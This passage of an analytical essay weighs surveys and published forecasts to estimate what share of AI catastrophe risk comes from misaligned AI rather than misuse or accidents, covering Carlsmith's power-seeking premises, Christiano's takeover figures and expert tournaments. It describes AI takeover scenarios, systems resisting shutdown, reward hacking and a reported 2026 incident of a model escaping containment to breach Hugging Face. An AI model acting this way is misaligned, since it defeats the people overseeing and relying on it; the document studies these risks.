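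Kauk reports that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Simple repetition wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, but it concerns the size of the risk and not its causes, and price is a rough proxy for capability.

Rogue AI was the usual answer for 221 of the 241 models, but this consistency is also weak evidence because models trained on overlapping text can all repeat the same mistake. Having each model divide 100 points among the causes, under several wordings of the question, would be more informative. Kauk also suggests testing whether the stated risks persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs such tests, the 88% shouldn't change anyone's estimate of group A's share by much.

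### Asking about loss of control

Kauk borrowed the question from a survey that AI Impacts has run four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers with recent papers in leading AI venues. That round included three versions of the question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The general version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause that outcome. The second named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the third added a 100-year limit to the general version.

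| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Dividing the second row by the first doesn't give the share of the risk that comes from loss of control, because the result is above 100% for both the medians (200%) and the means (120%). Every catastrophe that results from our inability to control AI also results from advances in AI, so the narrower question should have received the lower answers.

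Each researcher saw only one of the three versions, so no individual made this mistake. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means could be due to chance, but this is unlikely. Given how widely the answers varied, two random groups of this size with the same opinions would differ by that much less than 1% of the time. The 2022 round had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the general question, but its groups of about 150 people were too small to rule out chance on their own.

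The wording probably made the difference. "Future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of ways AI could end in disaster, and someone who thinks of few will give a low number. The second version names one, and a disaster with a stated cause is easier to imagine. The general question may therefore produce estimates that are too low, the specific question may produce estimates that are too high, or both. The survey results don't show which. An estimate of the risk from misaligned AI may have the same problem if the question asked only about misaligned AI, so dividing it by someone's answer to a general question could give a misleading result.

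The answers to the two questions also differed less than the medians suggest. Survey respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. With the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and with the control question 51% did. That difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

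Even consistent answers wouldn't have measured group A's share, because "inability to control" covers more than conflicting goals. If an automated launch system malfunctions and nobody can stop it in time, people have lost control of an AI system that has no goals of its own.

In another part of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. More than 80% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The researchers surveyed evidently thought AI more likely to pursue goals in unexpected ways than to seek power.

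This doesn't show that the researchers thought group A was a small part of the risk. A trait can have a probability below 50% and still be much more likely than catastrophe, which the median respondent put at 5%. And even if power-seeking systems are unlikely overall, they could be involved in most of the futures that end in catastrophe.

### The results that came out in September 2026

The fourth round of the survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can double after a modest shift in opinion if that shift takes the proportion of people who answer at least 10% past one half.

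Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2% for the three versions together, with 1,489 respondents, 51% of whom put the risk at 10% or more. It doesn't give a separate result for the control question. Since the general version had a mean of 18.3%, the other two must have averaged about 18% between them. That average would fit equally well with a repeat of 2023, when the control question came out higher than the general one and the 100-year question lower, or with all three coming out the same.

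The new round therefore raises the total but doesn't show which cause accounts for the increase. The survey's organisers also think the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that supplied the names. This gap could matter because those researchers work most closely with the systems whose goals are in question, though it isn't obvious whether they would give group A a larger or smaller share.

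### Worry and priority are not probability

The AI Impacts surveys also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and respondents seem more concerned about misuse than misalignment. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, around 70% of respondents thought dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures for two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals were 46% and 43%.

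But the top scenario, at 83%, was AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, and few people think deepfakes are the most likely way for humanity to end. Respondents could be extremely concerned about a harm because it was almost certain, would be terrible, or was already happening. Grace and colleagues say that a scenario's likelihood can't be separated from its severity in the answers. Respondents also rated each scenario on its own, so the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. The probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* have the same limitation, since its experts assessed 24 risks one at a time and a single disaster could count under several of them.

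Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with the median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey, because someone can put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something that affects their work every day.

Preferences about where to spend effort measure shares of the risk even less directly. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed people due to attend. The published results cover 59 respondents. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question didn't mention AI, so these estimates cover all causes.

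The survey also asked whether people who work on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each type of risk, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14. A reader could conclude that these specialists now see human takeover, which belongs mostly to group B, as the larger danger.

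That conclusion doesn't follow, because the question was about changes to the current allocation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a respondent attributes 15 percentage points of risk to misaligned AI, which 1,000 people work on, and 5 points to human takeover, which 20 people work on. Ten more people might reduce the risk from misaligned AI by a hundredth, or 0.15 points, and the risk from human takeover by a tenth, or 0.5 points. This respondent should vote for more work on human takeover, even though they believe misaligned AI is three times as dangerous.

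Some of the respondents' comments show this kind of reasoning. One said their answers focused on which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted less of the community's effort to go to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. One supporter of more work on human takeover thought the threat was important, but also thought politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

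It was also unclear whether the question assumed a fixed or a growing budget. Respondents who imagined a fixed budget could only give more to work on human takeover by taking resources from something else, while those who imagined a growing one could vote for more of everything. In the discussion of the results, a critic said that the organisers had invited guests who largely shared an outlook and had recommended widely read memos promoting work on human takeover. One organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, but accepted that there was some effect.

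The slight preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who thought AI that can do most jobs would arrive after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment. The two groups may disagree about how dangerous misaligned AI is, or only about how urgent the work is now.

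## Using estimates made for misaligned AI alone

Another possible way to find the shares is to use the separate estimates that some researchers have published for misaligned AI. Subtracting a person's estimate for misaligned AI from their estimate for all AI catastrophes leaves the probability they give to groups B and C. If someone puts the total at 20% and misaligned AI at 12%, that leaves 8 percentage points for groups B and C, and group A's share is 12 in 20, or 60%.

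The two figures have to refer to the same outcome, period and conditions. The figure for misaligned AI also has to cover all of group A and nothing else, but even the most careful estimate of this kind covers only part of the group.

### What counts as a dangerous system

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity permanently by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns systems with three properties:

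- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: the system uses a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve its objectives.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model is good enough to show the system what it would gain from having more power over people and its surroundings. Such a system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person could, and it would use the answer in its plans.

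The Go program AlphaGo has the second property but not the third, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. Writing a business plan on request isn't enough alone to qualify a language model, since it may not be choosing its words to advance any objective. A system that can only answer questions might still qualify if it plans its answers, so limiting a system to text doesn't guarantee that its failures fall into group C.

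Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a mind. He notes that people dispute whether even humans "actually" choose actions by consulting a model and a set of objectives. For his purposes, humans only need to do something close enough to this for us to predict their behaviour that way, and he applies the same standard to machines. He doesn't require any particular algorithm, an explicitly stored goal or a stable set of values, and he leaves open whether such systems would deserve moral concern. A system that only behaves as if it had goals can therefore meet the definition, and a deflationist can accept the definition if they think machines could ever be predictable in this way.

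He says confusion about ideas such as agency is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He considers dropping these ideas and talking only about AI systems that cause catastrophes nobody intended, but this wouldn't explain why anyone should expect such behaviour. His explanation, like Sienicki and Sienicki's, is that power helps with almost any objective. He gives a small example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders scored only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but the teams learned strategies that depended on controlling movable blocks and ramps.

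Like Shah and colleagues, Carlsmith separates misalignment from plain error, such as an AI trader's wrong forecast of a share price. He also separates it from power-seeking. If an AI running a power grid cuts off electricity to one of two towns in a storm because its objective is faulty, its behaviour is misaligned, but it isn't trying to gain or keep power. Carlsmith thinks people could probably contain such harm before it became existential, since the system wouldn't resist correction. His estimate therefore covers only misaligned systems that seek power.

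### Six premises and a product

Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six hold.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
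| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Much of the argument is about the middle rows. Carlsmith gives the third premise only a 40% probability because ordinary testing should expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them, and because companies have reasons to avoid products they can't control. He expects smaller failures to provide warning before one that does a trillion dollars of damage. Even that would be only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of ending human control.

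He called the resulting 5% "highly-unstable". His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but gave no revised figures for the premises.

According to a footnote, the estimate excludes scenarios in which AI empowers people in the wrong ways, which removes most of group B. It also excludes scenarios in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. These belong to group A, so the estimate is too low for that group as a whole. The six premises also don't cover some power-seeking scenarios, such as someone building a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

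The final premise is true by definition if any permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe. Treating it as certain raises Carlsmith's own estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%, but it more than doubles the estimate from another set of answers. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's post about the results, gives their medians as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, or 0.5% without the last premise.

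The superforecasters were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises, including the difficulty of building safe systems, but far more optimistic that people would contain the failures. He lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, partly because he wasn't sure how well their track record applies to forecasts over many decades, and partly because the last premise is largely a question of ethics.

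### Why both figures must come from the same person

The median respondent to the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers put the risk of any AI catastrophe at about 10%. Subtracting the report's original 5% from that total leaves 5 points for groups B and C. After the report's estimate rose in May 2022, the same subtraction gives a negative number, even though none of the survey's respondents had changed their minds about misuse or war. The remainder partly reflects how worried one person is compared with the respondents. The two figures also cover different periods, since the survey's question had no deadline and the report stops at 2070.

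The same problem can arise with two surveys of similar people. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked researchers how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. This is close to group A, though it could include plain malfunctions. The 44 respondents gave a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. The 2020 survey drew on several of the same organisations and asked about AI catastrophes of every kind, but its mean was 23%. Subtracting the 2021 mean from the 2020 mean would give groups B and C a probability of minus 17%.

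Some of the gap comes from who answered. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. Their mean answer in Bensinger's survey was 80%, but the mean for respondents from other named organisations was 28%, still above 23%. The format may account for more of the gap. The 2020 survey offered 14 answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem normal, while Bensinger let people write any number. His phrase "drastically less than it could have been" may also sound more probable than "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases meant roughly the same thing in these surveys.

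### People who published both parts

Christiano gave both parts in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his figures, which cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | AI takeover | Other causes | Total | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die | 11% | 9% | 20% | 55% |
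| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 22% | 24% | 46% | 48% |

The 22% estimate for takeover consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build. Both belong to group A, because in both cases the systems that take over have goals that conflict with human intentions.

In Christiano's estimates, takeover accounts for a slightly smaller share of the broader outcome than of the deaths. The broader outcome includes takeovers that end human control without killing most people, which make up half of his takeover probability. But it also includes 15 points for failures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy, which more than offset the added takeovers.

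The 24 points for other causes include some risks that are not AI risk, such as wars during the rapid change after powerful AI arrives and mistakes that people make as technology accelerates. If AI were responsible for only half of those points, takeover's share of the AI risk would be 22 in 34, or 65%. Some of the 24 points might also come from misaligned AI that does permanent damage without taking over, which would raise group A's share too. So on these figures, 48% is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

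A comment under *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gives another reason to treat the remainder as too large. It describes a dictator whom AI keeps alive and in power, who might rule for a thousand years and then be followed by something much better. The damage in that case would be terrible but not irreversible. An estimate for "permanent dystopia" that includes this case is therefore too high, and most of the excess would be in group B.

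Christiano asked readers to treat these figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If the total rose from 33% to 66% while the estimate for takeover stayed at 22%, takeover's share of the total would fall from 67% to 33%. The two estimates probably move together to some extent, which would make the share vary less.

The share also depends on how hard people try to prevent a takeover. Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at 15% with the effort he expected people to make and about 50% with none, although he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. If the other 24 points stayed the same, those takeovers alone would make up 68% of the total in the no-effort case. Better safety work would therefore reduce group A's share even if nobody learned anything new about misuse or war.

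A reader who replied to Christiano with a similar breakdown gave 24% to takeover, about 7% to existential catastrophes from misuse and 36% to a good outcome. Takeover therefore makes up 77% of the catastrophe risk the reader listed. But the reader reserved the remaining 33% for futures that fit none of the categories, an allowance that few estimates of AI risk make so openly. If all of those futures were catastrophes outside group A, group A's share would fall to 38%. If they were all catastrophes inside it, its share would rise to 89%.

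Another published pair of estimates gives a very different share. A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The reviewer gave maybe 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Group A accounts for about 25% of the sum.

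These three people's answers show that someone can take AI risk seriously and put well under half of it in group A, but three people are too few to show how common that view is.

### Estimates without a matching total

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the following hundred years. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post, quotes his total for all causes as 16%. The post calls this the chance of extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over a full century. The 6-point difference isn't an estimate for groups B and C, because the total covers every source of existential catastrophe, including natural pandemics and asteroids.

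The total AI risk implied by Ord's estimates cannot exceed his 16% estimate for all causes, so it must lie between 10%, his figure for unaligned AI, and 16%. If "unaligned AI" means roughly what group A means, group A accounts for at least 10/16, or 63%, of the total AI risk.

More recent estimates often cover only takeover. In a 2026 comment, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He didn't estimate the total risk of AI catastrophe, which could be as high as 100%, so takeover's share of it could be as low as 35%. But he said takeover was the main reason he expected massive human fatalities in the next decade, so it presumably accounts for more than half of his estimate for mass death.

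Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, on average, and would lead to human extinction within 300 years about 25% of the time. Combined with the 35%, that makes the risk of extinction from a takeover about 9%. Subtracting the full 35% from someone's estimate of extinction risk would therefore remove too much, because the 35% includes many futures in which people survive under the control of machines.

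### Does multiplication make the estimate too low?

Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of premises has well-known problems, several of which he raises himself. When people judge a premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may also hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so every added premise lowers the result. If the right probability for each of six premises is 90% but a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%, the product is 26% instead of 53%.

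As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that a shorter argument can obscure how many separate things have to happen. Soares, who reviewed the report, thought the argument should instead treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. He gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the steps of a three-step version, which implies a risk of about 77%.

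When the superforecasters judged the whole argument at once, they put the risk at 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate steps. Multiplying medians can distort a result even if every forecaster is consistent, so the bias from splitting the argument into steps might be smaller than that. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a philanthropic fund called the Future Fund, used averages instead. It surveyed 42 people about the risk from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while their average answers to the separate steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplication seems to have lowered these estimates by a fifth to a quarter, which is noticeable but small compared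 with the disagreements between people.

The essay's main argument concerns uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and its conclusion is that the best estimate of the risk is only about 1.6%. Take three steps that all have to happen for a catastrophe to occur. For each step, we think the true probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, which averages to 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 12.5%. But there are eight equally likely combinations:

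- In one, all three steps are at 90%, and the risk is 73%.
- In three, a single step is at 10%, and the risk is 8%.
- In three, two steps are at 10%, and the risk is 0.9%.
- In one, all three steps are at 10%, and the risk is 0.1%.

In half of these worlds, the risk is below 1%, because a single unlikely step makes the product small. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses the same reasoning to conclude that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and it recommends research into which kind of world we are in.

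That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe. The average over the eight combinations is still 12.5%, which is the figure to use for a bet or decision made before anyone knows which combination is true. The example also assumes that the steps are independent. If they are either all at 90% or all at 10%, perhaps because they all depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI, the average risk rises to 36.5%. According to the essay, its result holds only under quite specific assumptions about the structure of the risk.

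### When the share changes too

These objections apply to an estimate for group A. Whether they also change group A's *share* of the total depends on how the person estimated the rest. The blogger got 2.6% for group A by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, but the 8% for other uses of AI is a single guess. If multiplying steps pushes estimates down, this lowered only the 2.6%, and group A's share should be higher than 25%. If the blogger had also broken misuse into five steps, the two biases might have roughly cancelled out.

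The choice between an average and a typical value can have a much larger effect. Suppose someone takes the average of 18.7% from the essay's survey and adds 10 points, guessed directly, for groups B and C. Group A's share is then 65%, or 70% with the directly elicited 23.2%. If they used the typical value of 1.6% instead and kept the 10 points, group A's share would fall to 14%, only because the uncertainty about group A was summarised differently.

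*'Dissolving' AI Risk* also added a step for misuse, in which respondents gave an average chance of 62.5% that nobody would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. Its stated reason is that Carlsmith's model doesn't separate misuse from loss of control, but his footnote does separate them. Anyone who followed him in leaving misuse out of the other steps would therefore be removing it twice. Without the extra step, the product would be 29.9%. The 62.5% isn't group A's share, because it doesn't measure how often deliberate misuse would succeed, and people could lose control of one AI system while someone misused another.

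Disagreement about a single premise can change the total risk, group A's share of it, or both. Suppose someone accepts the original 5.1% for misaligned power-seeking and adds 5 points for groups B and C, so group A makes up about half of the total. If they raise the first premise, that the dangerous systems become possible, from 65% to the superforecasters' 80%, group A rises to 6.3%. Group B also needs capable agents, so it should rise in proportion. Group A's share therefore stays at about half if the other 5 points all belong to group B, but rises to 56% if they all belong to group C, which doesn't need such systems.

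The third premise, on the difficulty of building systems that won't seek power, mainly affects group A. Changing its probability from 40% to the superforecasters' 58% raises group A's risk to 7.4% and its share of the total to 60%, with the other 5 percentage points of risk unchanged. Arguments about alignment are therefore more informative about group A's share than arguments about when powerful AI will arrive.

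The scenarios missing from the premises also affect the share, because adding them raises only group A. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound for that reason, but readers tend to treat lower bounds as estimates. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter objected to publishing cautious minimum figures because readers anchor on the lowest number. Anyone who subtracts such a figure from a full estimate of AI risk will, by default, count some of the missing group A scenarios as misuse and accidents.

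## Using estimates for misuse, accidents and structural harm

Someone who distrusts subtraction could instead start with published forecasts of misuse, accidents and structural harm. There are many of these forecasts, and few of the causes they include require an AI system with a conflicting goal. But most of them concern disasters far smaller than extinction, and some cover only a few years. Their relevance to existential risk depends on whether larger disasters have the same mix of causes.

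### Fifty deaths or 800 million

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the general public. Superforecasters usually give lower estimates than AI experts for the worst outcomes, but they gave a higher one for this much less severe event. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

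The forecasters most often expected harm from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Most of these events would belong to group B or C. A control system that miscalculates the load on a power line is still pursuing its operator's goal, and a criminal gang's hacking agent is doing what the gang wants.

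Some cyberattacks don't fit that description. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* mentions a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A much larger attack of this kind could belong to group A, since no operator would have wanted it.

The causes of an event that kills 50 people are weak evidence about the causes of a global catastrophe, which would kill at least 16 million times as many. The panel's median expert gave a global catastrophe directly caused by AI by 2050 a probability of 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, half the figures for 2100. Even 5% is only about a twelfth of the 62% for the smaller event by the same date. Comparing medians is imprecise, but it suggests that more than nine-tenths of the smaller event's probability comes from futures in which AI does not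 kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. The list of causes mostly describes those futures. Misaligned AI could cause the global catastrophe in all the other futures without appearing near the top of the list.

The survey's forecasts about democratic backsliding are the closest it comes to estimating structural harm. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that number to stay roughly the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five will be.

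Respondents who gave higher numbers argued that AI improves the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. Those tools are most useful to a government when they do what it wants, so this harm doesn't require misaligned AI. But the 25% isn't the probability that AI causes the backsliding, because some democracies might fail without AI. A country's classification in 2040 also doesn't show whether the change is permanent.

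### A million deaths or $100 billion by 2030

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a much higher threshold for deaths and a much shorter period. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the years to 2030. They answered in rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, they saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their answers (the Delphi method).

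The top level, "catastrophic", includes the million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as harms that are hard to count. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for six of the 24 risks. The last column is an inference from the study's definitions.

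| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | A, B or C |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | B or C |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | B or C |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | Mostly A |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | A, B or C |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | B or C |

The 17% for misalignment could be off by about a point because it is the sum of two rounded figures, the 9% risk with pragmatic precautions and the 8 points those precautions are estimated to remove. The order of the first five rows is also uncertain. For example, the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap.

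Axios reported that five risks stood out for their high probabilities, and its list includes false information but not misalignment. The study chose those five by their *average* severity across all five levels of harm. False information ranks high on that measure, but misalignment has a higher chance of a catastrophic outcome. An almost certain moderate harm can have a higher average severity than one that will probably be small but might be enormous.

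Even harm at that worst level doesn't always kill many people. Financial losses alone can meet the threshold, though Axios described the figures for the top risks as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that, with rapid AI progress, the losses for 2031 will be at least $93 billion. A very bad year for online fraud could come close to counting as a catastrophe. The Delphi experts also gave environmental harm a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome even with pragmatic precautions, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. That figure makes more sense as a forecast of economic or ecological damage than of a million deaths by 2030.

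Dividing the 17% for misalignment by the total for all the risks doesn't give misalignment's share of the risk, because the categories overlap and several catastrophes could happen within five years. If a company rushes out a system that can design pathogens and terrorists use it to start a pandemic, the deaths count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The probabilities can therefore add up to more than 100% without contradiction. The six in the table total 107%, and all 24 must total more than 210%, because 18 are above 10% and the other six are above 5%.

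*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the experts did not estimate the probability of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are probably correlated. If one person held all the average views, that probability would be between 21.5%, the highest average for any single outcome, and 100%. Catastrophes from misalignment would then occur in 17% to 79% of the catastrophic futures. This range is too wide to support any claim about group A's share.

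The experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so no single person held all these views. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 68 in competitive dynamics. The study acknowledges that experts might be especially worried about the risks they work on, so a difference of a few points between two risks could reflect who rated them.

The name of the misalignment category could also have affected the answers. The experts saw it labeled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and some objected that AI has no goals of its own. One attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model. But the category's definition includes reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its training objective, and this requires only as-if goals. If some experts gave low numbers because they rejected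 the words "its own goals", the 17% is too low as an estimate for group A. But the definition also covers systems that merely violate ethical standards, which could make the figure too high.

Misalignment is one of several serious risks at this threshold and over this period, and most of the others can cause catastrophic damage without misalignment.

### From mass death to extinction

To check whether that holds for worse disasters, we need forecasts from the same people at two levels of severity. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters. Here "extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

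| Cause, by 2100 | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a fraction of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. AI accounts for 27% of the total risk of global catastrophe from these four causes and 82% of the total risk of extinction. If we instead divide by the superforecasters' separate estimates for all causes together, which were 9.05% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, AI's share rises less, from 24% to 38%. Medians for individual causes don't necessarily add up to the median for the total, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but AI's share is larger for extinction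 in both calculations. The AI experts in the tournament were more worried, with medians of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Their extinction estimate was 25% of their catastrophe estimate, a higher ratio than the superforecasters'.

These figures compare AI with other dangers, but the AI row doesn't separate misaligned AI from misused AI. They still allow a rough check on how much of the extinction risk from AI could come from war and pathogens. Suppose that every AI catastrophe in the superforecasters' 2.13% was a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI had made possible, and that these ended in extinction as often as those that don't involve AI. They would then contribute at most about 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk, a tenth of the 0.38% that the superforecasters gave for extinction from AI.

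The other nine-tenths would have to come from catastrophes that end in extinction much more often, and misaligned AI is the obvious candidate. But AI might also make wars and pandemics deadlier than ordinary ones, in which case groups B and C could account for more than a tenth. The tournament's participants listed nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as ways for AI to cause extinction, and in principle a person could order an AI agent to use any of them.

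The pathogen figures are also less reliable than the others. The Institute's funders worried about spreading hazardous information, so the organisers left the separate questions about engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them in a one-off survey afterwards. Those answers did not go through the same rounds of argument. Still, the ratio for AI is about 14 times that for engineered pathogens, a gap too large for modest errors to remove.

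In these forecasts, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk also rises with the time horizon. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 1% of their median for an AI catastrophe by that year. The ratio was 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. For the AI experts, it was 6%, 22% and 25% for the same three years. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070.

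One explanation is that participants pictured the earlier catastrophes as accidents or attacks involving fairly limited systems, and the later ones as involving systems that could defeat humanity. If so, group A's share grows with the horizon as well as with the severity. But better AI would also give people deadlier weapons, so the rising ratio doesn't show how much of the growth comes from group A. The first superforecaster ratio also uses a median of 0.0001% (one in a million), and few people can tell that from a probability ten times larger.

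The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, so the dates they predicted are the part most likely to be outdated. Someone who now expects powerful AI decades earlier than they did might apply their ratio for 2100 to a much nearer year. A five-year forecast made in 2026 would then be less clearly about misuse and accidents than one made in 2022.

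### Why an adversary that adapts is more dangerous

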